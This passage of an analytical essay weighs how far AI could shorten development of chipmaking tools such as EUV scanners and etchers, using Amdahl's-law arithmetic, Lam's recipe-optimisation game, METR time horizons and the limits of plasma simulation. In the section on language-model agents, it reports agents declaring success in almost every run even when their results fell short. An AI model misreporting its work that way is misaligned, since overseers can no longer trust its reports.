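The engineer calls the 20 to 30% estimate "ultimately a guess", and the post contains no calculation that leads from the bottlenecks to that figure. The engineer claims 70 to 80% confidence in the list of bottlenecks, based on more than three years of building AI for fabs, but much less in the assumptions about AGI. The post also gives ASML's EUV shipments as about 65 machines a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. ASML delivered 48 in 2025, so the quarterly figure is more than five times too high. The mistake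 doesn't hurt the argument, since scarcer scanners would make the bottleneck tighter, but it is a reason to check the other figures. The engineer also says that the AI model Claude did much of the research and writing before the engineer reviewed every line.

The larger problem for judging development time is the estimate's horizon of two to three years. If AI had halved the time needed to develop tools, immersion lithography would have taken three years instead of six, and High-NA at least five. Almost no tool started tomorrow would reach volume production within two to three years, so the estimate of 20 to 30% would be much the same whether or not AI halved development time. The engineer's reasons are more useful here than the number, because a toolmaker has to wait for the same wafers and endurance tests.

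### Suppliers, and the example of China

*Terafab*, by the blogger fernandovd, challenges Elon Musk's March 2026 announcement that his companies would build a chip complex able to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. The blogger has years of experience with EUV at ASML, including work on the image sensors inside the machines, and calculates that the complex would need around 430 EUV scanners. Chipmakers had about 330 production machines worldwide at the end of 2025. ASML can't just build more, because the limits are further up its supply chain. Zeiss, for instance, finishes EUV mirrors partly by hand and depends on a small number of polishers who trained for years.

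This argument is also about output, with hardly any mention of AI doing the engineering. It is relevant to development because parts for prototypes come from the same suppliers. If Zeiss is already working at full capacity, mirrors for an experimental scanner have to compete for production time with mirrors for machines that ASML has sold.

Fernandovd also claims that creating a leading-edge chipmaking process from nothing would take a decade "even with infinite capital", and that China still can't match ASML after pursuing its own chip industry for more than two decades with enormous state support. A Chinese team reportedly had a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, which fernandovd compares to where ASML was in 2008.

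China's experience is good evidence that money and determination don't produce a scanner quickly, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because China may have lacked the expertise that AI would supply. AI Futures Project cites a 2021 survey in which seven experts rated people with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. Sources in China's EUV project also said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. An optimist can conclude that expertise was the scarce input. A skeptic can answer that people gained this expertise by working on the machines, and that an AI would have to get it the same way.

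Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes a position between the two camps. It predicts that AI will eventually do research better than people and will add 3 to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. For chip research, robotics and biomedicine, it predicts that the limit will most likely be experimental throughput, the number of experiments that laboratories can run in a given time.

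### The arithmetic of a faster cycle

A simple formula shows how much these positions differ in practice. Let *f* be the share of the development cycle that engineers spend on thinking, which here means design, analysis and decisions. The rest of the cycle, 1 − *f*, is physical: building, running and measuring. If AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, the new length of the cycle, as a fraction of the old one, is

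$$L = (1 - f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

and development becomes 1/*L* times as fast. Computer scientists use the same formula, under the name Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

If *f* = 0.4, the share in the earlier example of a 20-week round, and AI thinks ten times as fast as people, then *L* = 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64. Development is about 1.6 times as fast, and a ten-year project takes 6.4 years. If AI also halves the physical time, either by making half the rounds unnecessary or by halving the physical time in each round, and the total amount of thinking stays the same, then *L* = 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.34. Development is then about 2.9 times as fast, and the ten-year project takes 3.4 years.

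The table gives the gain for other shares of thinking time. The column for thinking 1,000 times as fast uses the top of the Samsung engineer's range.

| Share of the cycle spent on thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Thinking 10 times as fast, physical time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

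Unless thinking takes up most of the development cycle, how fast the AI thinks makes little difference. If thinking takes 40% of the cycle, going from 10 times human speed to 1,000 times raises the overall speedup only from 1.6 times to 1.7. Halving the physical time does far more. Shulman describes a similar effect in human population growth. The time it takes to raise a child didn't hold the economy back when technology took a thousand years to double, but it did once technology could double in 20. Similarly, a six-month wait for wafers matters little when the analysis takes years, but it becomes the main obstacle once the analysis takes only an afternoon.

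The share *f* is very uncertain. For EUV, it changes by 0.3 depending on whether the mixed work of 2010 to 2017 counts as thinking. If the true value for EUV was between 0.3 and 0.6, thinking ten times as fast would have shortened the 23 years to between about 17 years (at 0.3) and about 11 (at 0.6).

The formula also shows what developing a tool in "months" would require. If 40% of High-NA's ten years went to thinking, about six years went to physical work. Even if an AI did all the thinking instantly, the physical work would have to go about six times faster to finish within a year.

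The formula overstates AI's benefit in one respect, because it treats thinking and physical work as sequential, whereas engineers often analyse one result while they wait for the next part. Speeding up analysis that would have been finished before the part arrived anyway saves no time. So *f* should count only the thinking that holds up the project, which is probably a smaller share than the engineers' timesheets would suggest.

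Some delays also fit neither half of the formula, such as ASML's early hesitation over EUV and the handoffs between organisations, which Applied Materials wants to remove. Better analysis might help a board decide sooner, but companies would still have to commit the money and share their data. Binder treats slow adoption of AI as minor because a few years is little compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive, but a delay of that length matters a lot if the aim is to shorten a ten-year cycle.

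### How many rounds, and how long is each one?

Both sides accept that AI could make the thinking very fast, but they disagree about how many rounds of physical building and testing a new tool needs and how long each round has to last.

Optimists expect a very capable AI to need few rounds of real experiments, because it would choose them well and simulate many others. Inference Magazine makes this argument about AI research, where computing power limits the number of experiments. A system that could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it, so research could speed up a great deal with no extra computing power. The same should hold for an etcher or a light source, to the extent that anyone can predict its behavior. The Samsung engineer thinks that extent is small, because the steps in a fab interact in ways that current models don't capture, and because nobody can simulate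 a type of defect they don't yet know exists.

The length of each round is a harder problem for the optimists. Running ten experiments in parallel gives ten results in the time of one, which helps when engineers already know which ten they want. It doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or shorten a test meant to show what happens after a year. But skeptics have to show that engineers need to wait the full year and can't learn most of what they need from a shorter or harsher test.

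The engineer lists five developments that would count against the skeptical view:

- AI predicts yields accurately without running wafers.
- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- Concrete reaches full strength in hours instead of weeks.
- AI finds a different way to print fine patterns that avoids EUV and is quick to scale up.
- Another industry with complex physical products, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals, turns out to have used automation to do away with trial and error.

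The ASML and concrete items are mainly about how fast factories can grow. The yield item is the most relevant to tool development, and it is close to what Shulman expects simulation to achieve. If AI could predict yields, chipmakers would need far fewer test wafers to judge a new tool, but they would still have to find out how long the tool runs before it breaks.

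## What does AI already do inside toolmaking companies?

Toolmakers already use AI to design components, diagnose faults, tune process settings and write software. Nearly all the figures they have published measure one task at a time. No toolmaker seems to have published a comparison of how long similar development cycles took with and without AI, so any estimate of AI's effect on the whole cycle depends on guessing what share of the cycle each task takes up.

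### Component design and the EUV source

ASML's engineers have explored 12,000 candidate designs on a computer with AI's help. ASML does not say which components the designs were for, how many the engineers would have considered without AI, or how many they built. A wider search can produce a better part, but it saves time only if the first version the team builds is good enough to make a later version unnecessary, which would lower *N*, the number of build-test rounds. ASML has not reported whether this has happened.

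Searching for better designs one component at a time also has limits, because a lighter part that looks best on its own may shake the module next to it. An ASML engineer told Bits&Chips that the company constantly looks at cheaper materials and alternative designs but can't easily predict how they will affect overlay or image quality. He said simulation helps only if the models are connected at the level of the whole system. Faster computing shortens such studies, and Applied Materials reports that some of its process simulations now run up to 35 times faster, but the models still have to be accurate.

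Closer to the hardware, ASML uses AI to choose and calibrate the settings of its EUV light source, which reduces manual trial and error and gets the system started faster. In early tests at a customer, this also increased the power reaching the wafer, though ASML doesn't say by how much. This kind of calibration would probably have helped the San Diego team more in its final six months of adjustments than in the year it was stuck at 80 watts, when it did not yet understand the physics.

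ASML also uses AI to sharpen the images from its electron-beam inspection systems and to choose where on the wafer to look, so that the systems can inspect wafers faster. This could shorten the measuring part of a build-test round for anyone who uses the machines, including other toolmakers. ASML gives no figure for this either.

### Fault diagnosis

ASML's clearest measurement of time saved comes from early pilots with Mistral AI, a French AI company. An AI system that reads error logs and service records identified certain sub-system errors more than 70% faster, and as accurately as engineers did. If "70% faster" means 70% less time, a ten-hour diagnosis would take three hours.

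Faster diagnosis shortens development more when the fault appears quickly. Suppose a team runs a tin droplet generator of the 2017 kind until it fails, after about 780 hours, and then needs ten hours to find out why. Cutting the diagnosis to three hours shortens the round from 790 hours to 783, or by less than 1%. The saving is much larger for a fault that engineers can reproduce in minutes but can't explain. Even then, someone has to design the fix, make any new part and check that the fix works, and the 70% cut in diagnosis time doesn't include that work. The pilots also covered only "certain" errors, which may well have been the ones that suited the method.

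Some of this time can be saved without language models. In May 2022, ASML began using a diagnostic system called T-iPPS, which helps engineers trace performance problems to a particular piece of software. When a new software release caused trouble on an EUV system, the team responsible for productivity spent a couple of days looking for the cause and didn't find it. According to Bits&Chips, colleagues then ran the diagnostic system on a test bench, without a scanner, and found the faulty component within an hour. This is one anecdote from the people who built the system, but the saving is larger than in the Mistral pilots, and it came from recording better data about the machine.

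The partnership with Mistral also covers the automatic writing of technical documentation and agents that check software reliability and catch problems early. Mistral AI's *ASML accelerates advanced semiconductor lithography with Mistral* (2026) states that the aim is a shorter time to market, but reports no measurements of progress towards it.

### The Lam Research etching game

An etcher is of little use without a recipe, the combination of gas flows, pressure, electrical power, temperature and other settings that produces the right shape on the wafer. Lam Research (2024) says it sells its machines with a recipe that meets the customer's specification. Finding recipes is therefore part of a toolmaker's work, and the best experiment on humans and algorithms in that work is about finding recipes.

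Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam turned recipe development into a game in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). At Lam, an experiment on a real wafer costs more than a thousand dollars, and engineers typically try only about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes. The task in the game was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A player chose 11 settings, and a simulator returned six measurements, such as the hole's depth and width, and a picture of its cross-section. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the tool. The player who met all the targets for the least money won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting them all.

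Six engineers with doctorates played, three seniors with more than seven years' experience and three juniors with less than one. They nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time and tried four recipes per batch on average. All improved quickly at first and then slowed down, because near the target a change that corrected one measurement tended to spoil another. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress, and the best of them finished after spending $105,000.

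The algorithms were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, which estimates statistically how results depend on the settings and uses that estimate to pick the next test. They started with 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. In 300 attempts, they beat the best engineer 13 times. The researchers let one losing attempt run to the end, and it cost $739,000.

Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start and an algorithm finish. When the engineer handed over very early, the algorithms still lost more often than they won. When the engineer handed over late, he or she had already spent much of the money on the expensive final stage. At the best handover point, the best algorithm cut the median cost to $52,000, about half of what the engineer needed alone. The engineer contributed data and a narrower range of settings to search. The narrower range alone raised a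 random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, to 0.27%.

Lam Research announced that the method could cut costs by 50% and bring products to market sooner. But the experiment measured only cost, and halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. At four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for about 21 batches. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each. If the engineer and the algorithm each spent half of the $52,000, they needed about 18 batches in total, only about three fewer for half the money. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once might need fewer batches, and the researchers expect laboratories to see single-recipe batches as inefficient.

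The game also left out the variation in real wafers, instruments and machines. The team chose a simulator because that variation would have blurred the comparison. In real use, engineers might also interfere with the algorithms. The researchers expect them to find this hard to resist, because the algorithms changed many settings at once without explanation and sometimes ran tests that looked like steps backwards. Lam said in 2024 that it was already using this "human first, computer last" approach in its own process work, but gave no figures for the time saved.

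### Language-model agents on similar tasks

The 2023 algorithms did worse than engineers early on because they were given no information about plasma. Kanarik and colleagues suggested that building in such knowledge would let engineers hand over to the algorithms sooner. Language models already contain a good deal of it because their training data includes textbooks and papers on chipmaking, and researchers have begun to test whether this helps.

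*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), a study from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested agents built on two 2025 OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, on tuning atomic layer deposition in a simulated reactor. This process builds a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each reaction stops by itself once the surface is full, so the agents had to find the shortest exposure times that would fill the surface. They received no data from earlier processes.

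The agents reported success in 199 of 200 runs, but this means only that they declared themselves finished. GPT-5 needed five to nine experiments on average when it started from reasonable exposure times, and 10 to 18 when it started from times that were much too short. In the hardest case, it stopped on average when the film was growing at 86% of its full rate, and still reported success every time. Repeated runs on the same problem also gave noticeably different answers. The task had two settings, compared with 11 in Lam's game, so it tests basic competence. Today's models are much stronger than either of these models and would probably make fewer such mistakes.

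Optical proximity correction is a harder test. Light distorts the shapes it prints, so chipmakers alter the pattern on the reticle to compensate. The recipe can include tens of thousands of lines of local rules, and a rule that fixes one spot can damage another. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model the process manuals, tools for examining the layout, and ten trials per case on commercial simulation software. After each trial, the model wrote down what it had learned and under what conditions the lesson applied, and it consulted these notes before the next trial.

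Across ten samples of the layer that forms transistor gates, the worst edge misplacement fell from an average of 18.3 nanometres to 5.4. On ten samples of the first layer of wiring, it fell from 22.1 to 15.7. Bayesian optimisation, with the same number of trials, barely improved on the starting recipes, because it could only adjust settings that someone had chosen in advance, while the agent could write new rules. When the researchers stopped the agent from updating its notes, the error on the gate layer fell only to 8.1 nanometres. The model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so a leading model might have done better.

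These agents do some of the early, exploratory work that the 2023 algorithms did badly. But Li and colleagues compared theirs with seven other automatic methods, not with human engineers, so it is hard to tell how an agent would compare with Lam's $105,000. Their results also come from simulations using an academic model of a 45-nanometre process, which is many generations old. ASML has used AI in proximity correction for more than a decade, and in January 2026 it completed an early validation, with a customer, of its first generative AI feature for that task.

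If such results carry over to real wafers, tuning a process on a machine that already works would take fewer rounds. A new etcher needs this tuning before a chipmaker will buy it, so fewer rounds could shorten its development. But the machine's design was fixed, so the agents did not have to decide whether the chamber needed a different shape or wait for someone to build one.

### Tool software and coding agents

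Much of a modern tool is software. The millions of lines of code in an EUV scanner control the dose of light, keep the reticle and wafer moving in step, and schedule everything else the machine does. ASML's software engineers told Bits&Chips that they run 60,000 automatic tests on their code. Toolmakers don't publish how much of the development schedule software takes up, and it can't be inferred from the size of the code.

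AI has advanced furthest in software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

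A coding agent with a horizon of twenty-seven hours, or more than three working days, could plausibly write a new diagnostic module for a scanner or track down the kind of software fault that took ASML's productivity team a couple of days. It would fail about half the time on tasks of that length, but a large set of automatic tests can catch many failures with little effort, and the agent can try again.

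ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The 27-hour figure could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The difference between tests and daily work may matter more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had released about AI use in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A toolmaker's code, much of it old and tied to particular hardware, is probably more like that internal work than like METR's tasks.

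Models are also weaker at tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models largely on problems that a computer can mark, and marking is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is in much of toolmaking. A program can test a change to a scheduling routine in minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether a new mirror coating was a good idea.

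### More code, but few more releases

Even within software, AI has so far increased the number of finished products much less than it has sped up coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use didn't show in the data. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

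| What the developers produced | Output after adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, meaning steps such as review and release that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model gives a sense of how strict this is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into a product, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight (an invented figure).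 Final output is then

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an unlimited supply raises it by only 26% unless people put more effort into the next stage or AI takes over some of it.

The study has some weaknesses as a guide to toolmaking. A release can contain more than it used to, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. They found little sign of improvement, since total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they examined. The data on developers also end in December 2025. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply when a stronger model arrived late that year, so 180% is probably too low for today's agents. Releases may have risen too, if newer agents can do more of the reviewing.

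Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. Still, a toolmaker has at least as many steps between writing code and delivering a product as GitHub developers do. Those developers can usually test a program on the computer they wrote it on. ASML's engineers can do some of their testing on a bench, but a change that affects how the scanner moves or exposes wafers eventually needs time on a real machine, and AI that writes more changes will lengthen the queue for machine time.

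## Can simulation replace physical prototypes?

The queue for machine time would shrink if engineers could simulate most changes first. Toolmakers already simulate a great deal, but a simulation can fail for two reasons. Engineers may know the equations but lack the computing power to solve them in enough detail. Or they may be missing an input, such as a reaction rate or the state of a chamber wall, or have left out a process altogether. Faster chips and AI directly help with the shortage of computing power. Filling in a missing input or process usually requires a measurement, often on a machine much like the one under development. The mix of these problems differs between an etcher's plasma, the EUV light source and the contamination of mirrors.

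### The plasma in an etcher

Many etchers make their plasma between two metal plates. An alternating voltage, often at 13.56 million cycles a second, accelerates electrons in a thin gas. These electrons knock other electrons off atoms, turning the atoms into ions, and break molecules into reactive fragments. Electrons are light and reach the plates first, so a thin layer with few electrons, called the sheath, forms next to each surface. The electric field in the sheath drives ions straight down into the wafer, which lets the etcher cut a deep vertical hole. Fresh gas flows in and reaction products flow out, though some of the products stick to the chamber walls. The walls also absorb reactive fragments and release electrons, so the plasma depends on the condition of the walls, which can change from one wafer to the next.

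No single model covers all of this. A 300-millimetre wafer is about a billion times as wide as an atom, and a one-minute etch lasts some 800 million voltage cycles. Modellers therefore divide the work:

- Fluid models treat the electrons and ions as gases, with a density and an average energy at each point.
- Particle-in-cell models follow a large sample of individual electrons and ions and use random numbers to decide when they collide. They are slower, but they capture the few very fast electrons that an average hides.
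- Feature-scale models start from the particles that reach the wafer and work out how the shape of a single hole changes.

Hybrid models join several of these together. In a fluid model, each kind of particle obeys an equation of the form

$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial t} + \nabla \cdot \Gamma = S$$

where *n* is the density of the particles, Γ is their flow, and *S* is the rate at which reactions create or destroy them. A faster computer can solve this equation on a finer grid. It can't supply the reaction rates that go into *S*, or tell the modeller what the walls are like that day.

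Slow changes are also difficult to simulate. *AI4Plasma I* (Zou, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Huawei researchers, ran each simulation for at least 300 voltage cycles, until the plasma settled into a repeating pattern. A few hundred cycles last less than a thousandth of a second, so such a run cannot show a coating that builds up on the walls over a day of production.

In *Experimental validation of particle-in-cell/Monte Carlo collisions simulations* (2023), Park, Horváth and colleagues tested a particle-in-cell model against a real neon plasma. They measured the electron density at the centre with a microwave probe accurate to within 2%, and varied the gap between the plates from 50 to 90 millimetres. The model was off by 3 to 10% for gaps of 60 to 75 millimetres. The measured density was about twice the prediction at 50 millimetres and about 30% above it at 90 millimetres.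 Park and colleagues attribute these larger errors to the side walls and the edges of the plates, which their one-dimensional model left out. If they are right, a two- or three-dimensional model would remove much of the error but need more computing.

The 3 to 10% is only partly a prediction, because Park and colleagues chose one of the model's inputs to fit the measurements. That input is the number of electrons an arriving ion releases from the plate. They tried values from 0 to 0.3 per ion and kept 0.3 because it fitted best. That was the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have fitted even better. When they changed the pressure and voltage but kept the same value, the model's results stayed within a factor of two of the measurements.

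Neon is also an easier test than an etching gas, because it doesn't react with the surfaces around it. Park and colleagues say such comparisons are rare, partly because modellers have to repeat them for each gas mixture, reactor shape and set of operating conditions.

For gases that do etch, *QDB* (2017), a paper on a database of plasma reactions, compared a model of silicon etching with measurements from the chipmaker Infineon. The calculated etch rate rose with power and fell with pressure, as the measured rate did. But the modellers compared only these trends, and they set the model's power to 40% of the experiment's to allow for losses. An engineer could use such a model to decide whether to raise or lower the pressure, but would be unwise to rely on it to predict how deep a hole will be after one minute.

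### A tin droplet and two laser pulses

In the EUV source, the first laser pulse hits one side of a tin droplet about 30 micrometres across and vaporises a little of it. The vapour becomes a plasma and expands, pushing the rest of the droplet forward at around 100 metres a second and spreading it into a thin sheet. The main pulse then heats the tin until each atom has lost ten or more electrons. These ions emit light over a range of wavelengths, but the mirrors reflect only a band about 2% wide around 13.5 nanometres. The plasma also absorbs some of the light before it can escape and emits it again at other wavelengths, a part of the problem that modellers call radiation transport. The process leaves behind fast ions, vapour and small drops of tin as debris.

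Nobody can measure the pressure that shapes the droplet, according to *A radiation two-phase flow model for simulating plasma-liquid interactions* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026). For years, many modellers instead assumed how the pressure was spread over the droplet's surface. Their theories predicted a sheet that curves towards the laser, but the sheets in many experiments and in the most advanced EUV sources curve away from it.

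In *Laser-induced droplet deformation*, França, Schubert and colleagues (2025) reproduced the real curvature by assuming a different pressure pattern, with a wide peak and a short tail, and adjusting its width. This worked for laser beams from 0.3 to 0.8 times as wide as the droplet, though they note that other patterns could give a similar result. By then, chipmakers had been running sources with a first, shaping pulse for about ten years without a theory that got the shape of the sheets right.

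Qian and colleagues went further and calculated the pressure from the physics of the laser and the plasma. They simulated a 50-micrometre droplet hit by a pulse lasting ten billionths of a second, and report quantitative agreement with the measured size and speed of the sheet. Their simulation also produced a jet along the axis, which experimenters had seen but few earlier simulations had shown. The pressure still can't be measured, but better equations now let modellers calculate it instead of guessing. AI systems that are good at physics could plausibly find ways to calculate other missing inputs.

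Predictions of the light itself are less reliable. In *Review of the 1st EUV Light Sources Code Comparison Workshop*, Sheil, Versolato and colleagues (2022) compare results from modellers who ran their codes on identical tin plasmas. One quantity they compared was spectral purity, the share of the light between 5 and 20 nanometres that falls in the usable band. Three calculations assumed that the plasma was in thermal equilibrium. They agreed on the temperature at which purity peaks, but gave peak values of 30, 45 and 60%. Two calculations without that assumption gave peaks of 10 and 25%.

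This was a comparison between codes, so it doesn't give the error of any one of them. But at least one of the first three figures is wrong by 15 percentage points or more, whatever the true peak under equilibrium is.

The test plasmas had no shape or flow, so errors in the droplet's shape can't explain the spread. Much of it comes from the tin ions. The energy levels of an ion that has lost 10 to 14 electrons are very hard to calculate, and calculations also differ in how many excited states they include. Sheil and colleagues call for measured spectra of individual ions and more accurate calculations from basic quantum theory. More computing power could ease part of this problem too, by helping with the calculations.

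### What raised the power of the EUV source

The power that reaches the scanner is roughly

$$P_{\text{EUV}} \approx P_{\text{laser}} \times \eta \times (1 - m) \times c$$

Here η is the conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that the tin turns into usable light. The margin *m* is the share of power that the source holds back to keep the dose steady, and *c* is the share of the light that survives the trip to the scanner. Figures from Fomenkov and colleagues show that efficiency contributed most to the increase in power between 2011 and 2013. In 2011 the laser put about 8 kilowatts on the tin, with an efficiency of 0.8% and a margin of 45%. By 2013 those figures were about 12 kilowatts, 2.5% and 30%. The stronger laser raised the output by a factor of 1.5, the smaller margin by 1.3 and the higher efficiency by about 3. In both years, *c* works out at about a quarter.

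| Date | EUV power | Conversion efficiency | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | up to 10 W | 0.8% | Simple laser that the passing droplet itself triggered |
| 2011–2012 | 30 W | about 1% | Separate seed laser and amplifiers |
| 2013 | 50 W | 2.5% | First pulse to shape the droplet |
| early 2016 | 210 W | over 5% | Stronger seed laser and amplifiers, better-shaped tin |

ASML says the source in its first prototype of 2010 produced just one watt, and that 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, arrived in 2018, a year after it was first demonstrated. The company had a 500-watt prototype by 2022. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that ASML's strongest industrial source produced 600 watts in February 2026.

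The team did much of the exploratory work behind this rise on test sources. It varied the size of the flattened target on a stand-alone source to measure the effect on efficiency. It also compared targets of different shapes and densities on laboratory test sources and found that a diffuse cloud of tin worked better than a dense disc. The laboratory tests reached an efficiency of 6% and 375 watts in short bursts.

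Detailed simulation seems to have lagged behind the hardware. In October 2016, I-Connect007 carried an announcement that codes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, could accurately reproduce measurements from ASML's source. By then, ASML had already run a source at 210 watts for an hour. Steve Langer, who led the Livermore project, said the researchers could now "start to gain insight" into what made the source perform well or poorly. Michael Purvis of ASML expected the work to shorten the time to market of future sources. A conference abstract on the same collaboration, published by the optics society SPIE, describes its goal as identifying which physical processes a predictive model would need to include.

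ASML's Michael Lercel credited a mixture of modelling and experiment for the progress of early 2016, and Sheil and colleagues write that modelling has been important in guiding the source's development. Guiding experiments is different from replacing them, however, and the published accounts describe many results that models helped to explain but few designs that researchers found through modelling before anyone had tried them.

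The year the team spent stuck at 80 watts shows one reason why. New measurements of the module that isolates the seed laser allowed the team to make progress again, and ASML lists preventing feedback between the plasma and the laser among its main advances. If that feedback held the team up, even a perfect model of the tin plasma would not have shown the problem unless it also included the laser. An AI system might have suspected the laser sooner than people did, but it would still have needed the measurements to confirm the cause.

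Simulation is most clearly better than prototyping when the hardware doesn't exist yet. Hemminga and Versolato (2022), in *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range*, simulated tin droplets under lasers of many wavelengths and found the highest conversion efficiency near 4 micrometres. ASML's carbon dioxide lasers operate at 10.6 micrometres. Testing these wavelengths physically would require a powerful laser for each one, so even an uncertain simulation helps in deciding which to build. But the result applies to simple round droplets, and its accuracy depends on data about the same difficult tin ions.

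### Tin on the mirrors

Debris from the plasma lands on the collector mirror and dims it. ASML fills the source with thin hydrogen gas, which slows the fast tin ions. The plasma and its light also split some of the hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form a gas, stannane. Pumps remove most of the stannane, but some of it breaks up again on surfaces that already carry tin and leaves its tin behind. Fomenkov and colleagues write the net cleaning rate as

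$$K_{\text{net}} = K_{\text{form}} \times (1 - r)$$

where *K*<sub>form</sub> is the rate at which stannane forms and *r* is the share of the tin that comes back.

It is hard to predict whether the mirror will stay clean, because the rate at which tin lands on it and the rate at which hydrogen removes the tin are both large and nearly equal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 units of tin land every hour and the hydrogen removes 999, so the mirror slowly gets dirtier. An error of 1% would be excellent for a plasma model, but a model that overestimated the removal by that much would put it at 1,009 units an hour and wrongly predict that the mirror stays clean forever.

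A simulation that leaves out relevant physics can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources* (2023) reports that mirrors degraded more slowly as EUV power rose, and attributes this to the extra hydrogen atoms that the stronger source produced. A model that included the hydrogen chemistry could have predicted this, but one that counted only tin would have predicted faster degradation.

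Fomenkov and colleagues report that collector mirrors had survived more than 100 billion pulses by 2017. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 23 days of continuous firing. The industry's early target for critical parts was 30,000 hours. The measured lifetimes are not paired with predictions, so they can't be used to calculate an error to compare with the 3 to 10% for neon. An engineer would most want a simulation to predict how long a new mirror design will last, and field data on a mirror's lifetime don't test such a prediction on their own.

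Other contamination starts away from the plasma. Tin collects on the walls of the vessel, where it can block the exhaust, change the flow of gas or drip onto the upward-facing mirror. Small particles also bounce back off the walls. Heise's *EUV Lithography* names tin splatter as one reason EUV was not ready for production for years. Hydrogen can remove tin from a mirror in place, but debris can also damage the surface, as the Center for Plasma-Material Interactions' *Extreme Ultraviolet Light* (2024) points out, and cleaning doesn't repair that damage.

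Outgassing, the release of gas from materials in a vacuum, is similar. Engineers can simulate how a gas spreads through a scanner once they know where it comes from and how much there is. The amount can depend on how a supplier made and cleaned a part. For its first pre-production scanner, ASML found these amounts by testing every material.

Simulation is worst at predicting rare events. If a flake of tin breaks loose once a month, a model can estimate the damage only if somebody has included flaking in it. Otherwise it will predict no flakes, however many times it runs. An AI system might think of more possible causes of flaking than a team of engineers, and could add them to the model. Somebody would still have to run a real source and look for flakes to find out which causes matter and how often they produce flakes.

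### Speed and accuracy are separate claims

Most of the recent progress has been in speed. NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* describes the company's work with Applied Materials to run simulations on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used for AI. Process simulation runs 35 times faster, so some work that took days now finishes the same day. A program that links material defects to device performance runs up to ten times faster. A calculation of how electrons behave in a material took five days on 64 processor cores and now takes about two hours on one GPU.

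NVIDIA says the tenfold gain came "without sacrificing accuracy". The comparison is with the same program on ordinary processors, so NVIDIA is claiming that the faster version gives equally good answers. That doesn't show how close those answers are to a real device, and NVIDIA gives no comparison with measurements for any of the three.

Surrogate models, which learn to imitate a slow simulation, could bring larger gains. ASML says one could cut the time to simulate the flow of gas or liquid for a component of the EUV source from 24 hours to seconds. Simulating 1,000 versions of the component with the slow method would take one computer almost three years. But the surrogate first needs training examples, and each one requires a run of the slow simulation. If it needed 100 examples, those runs would take over three months on one computer, or a day on 100 computers.

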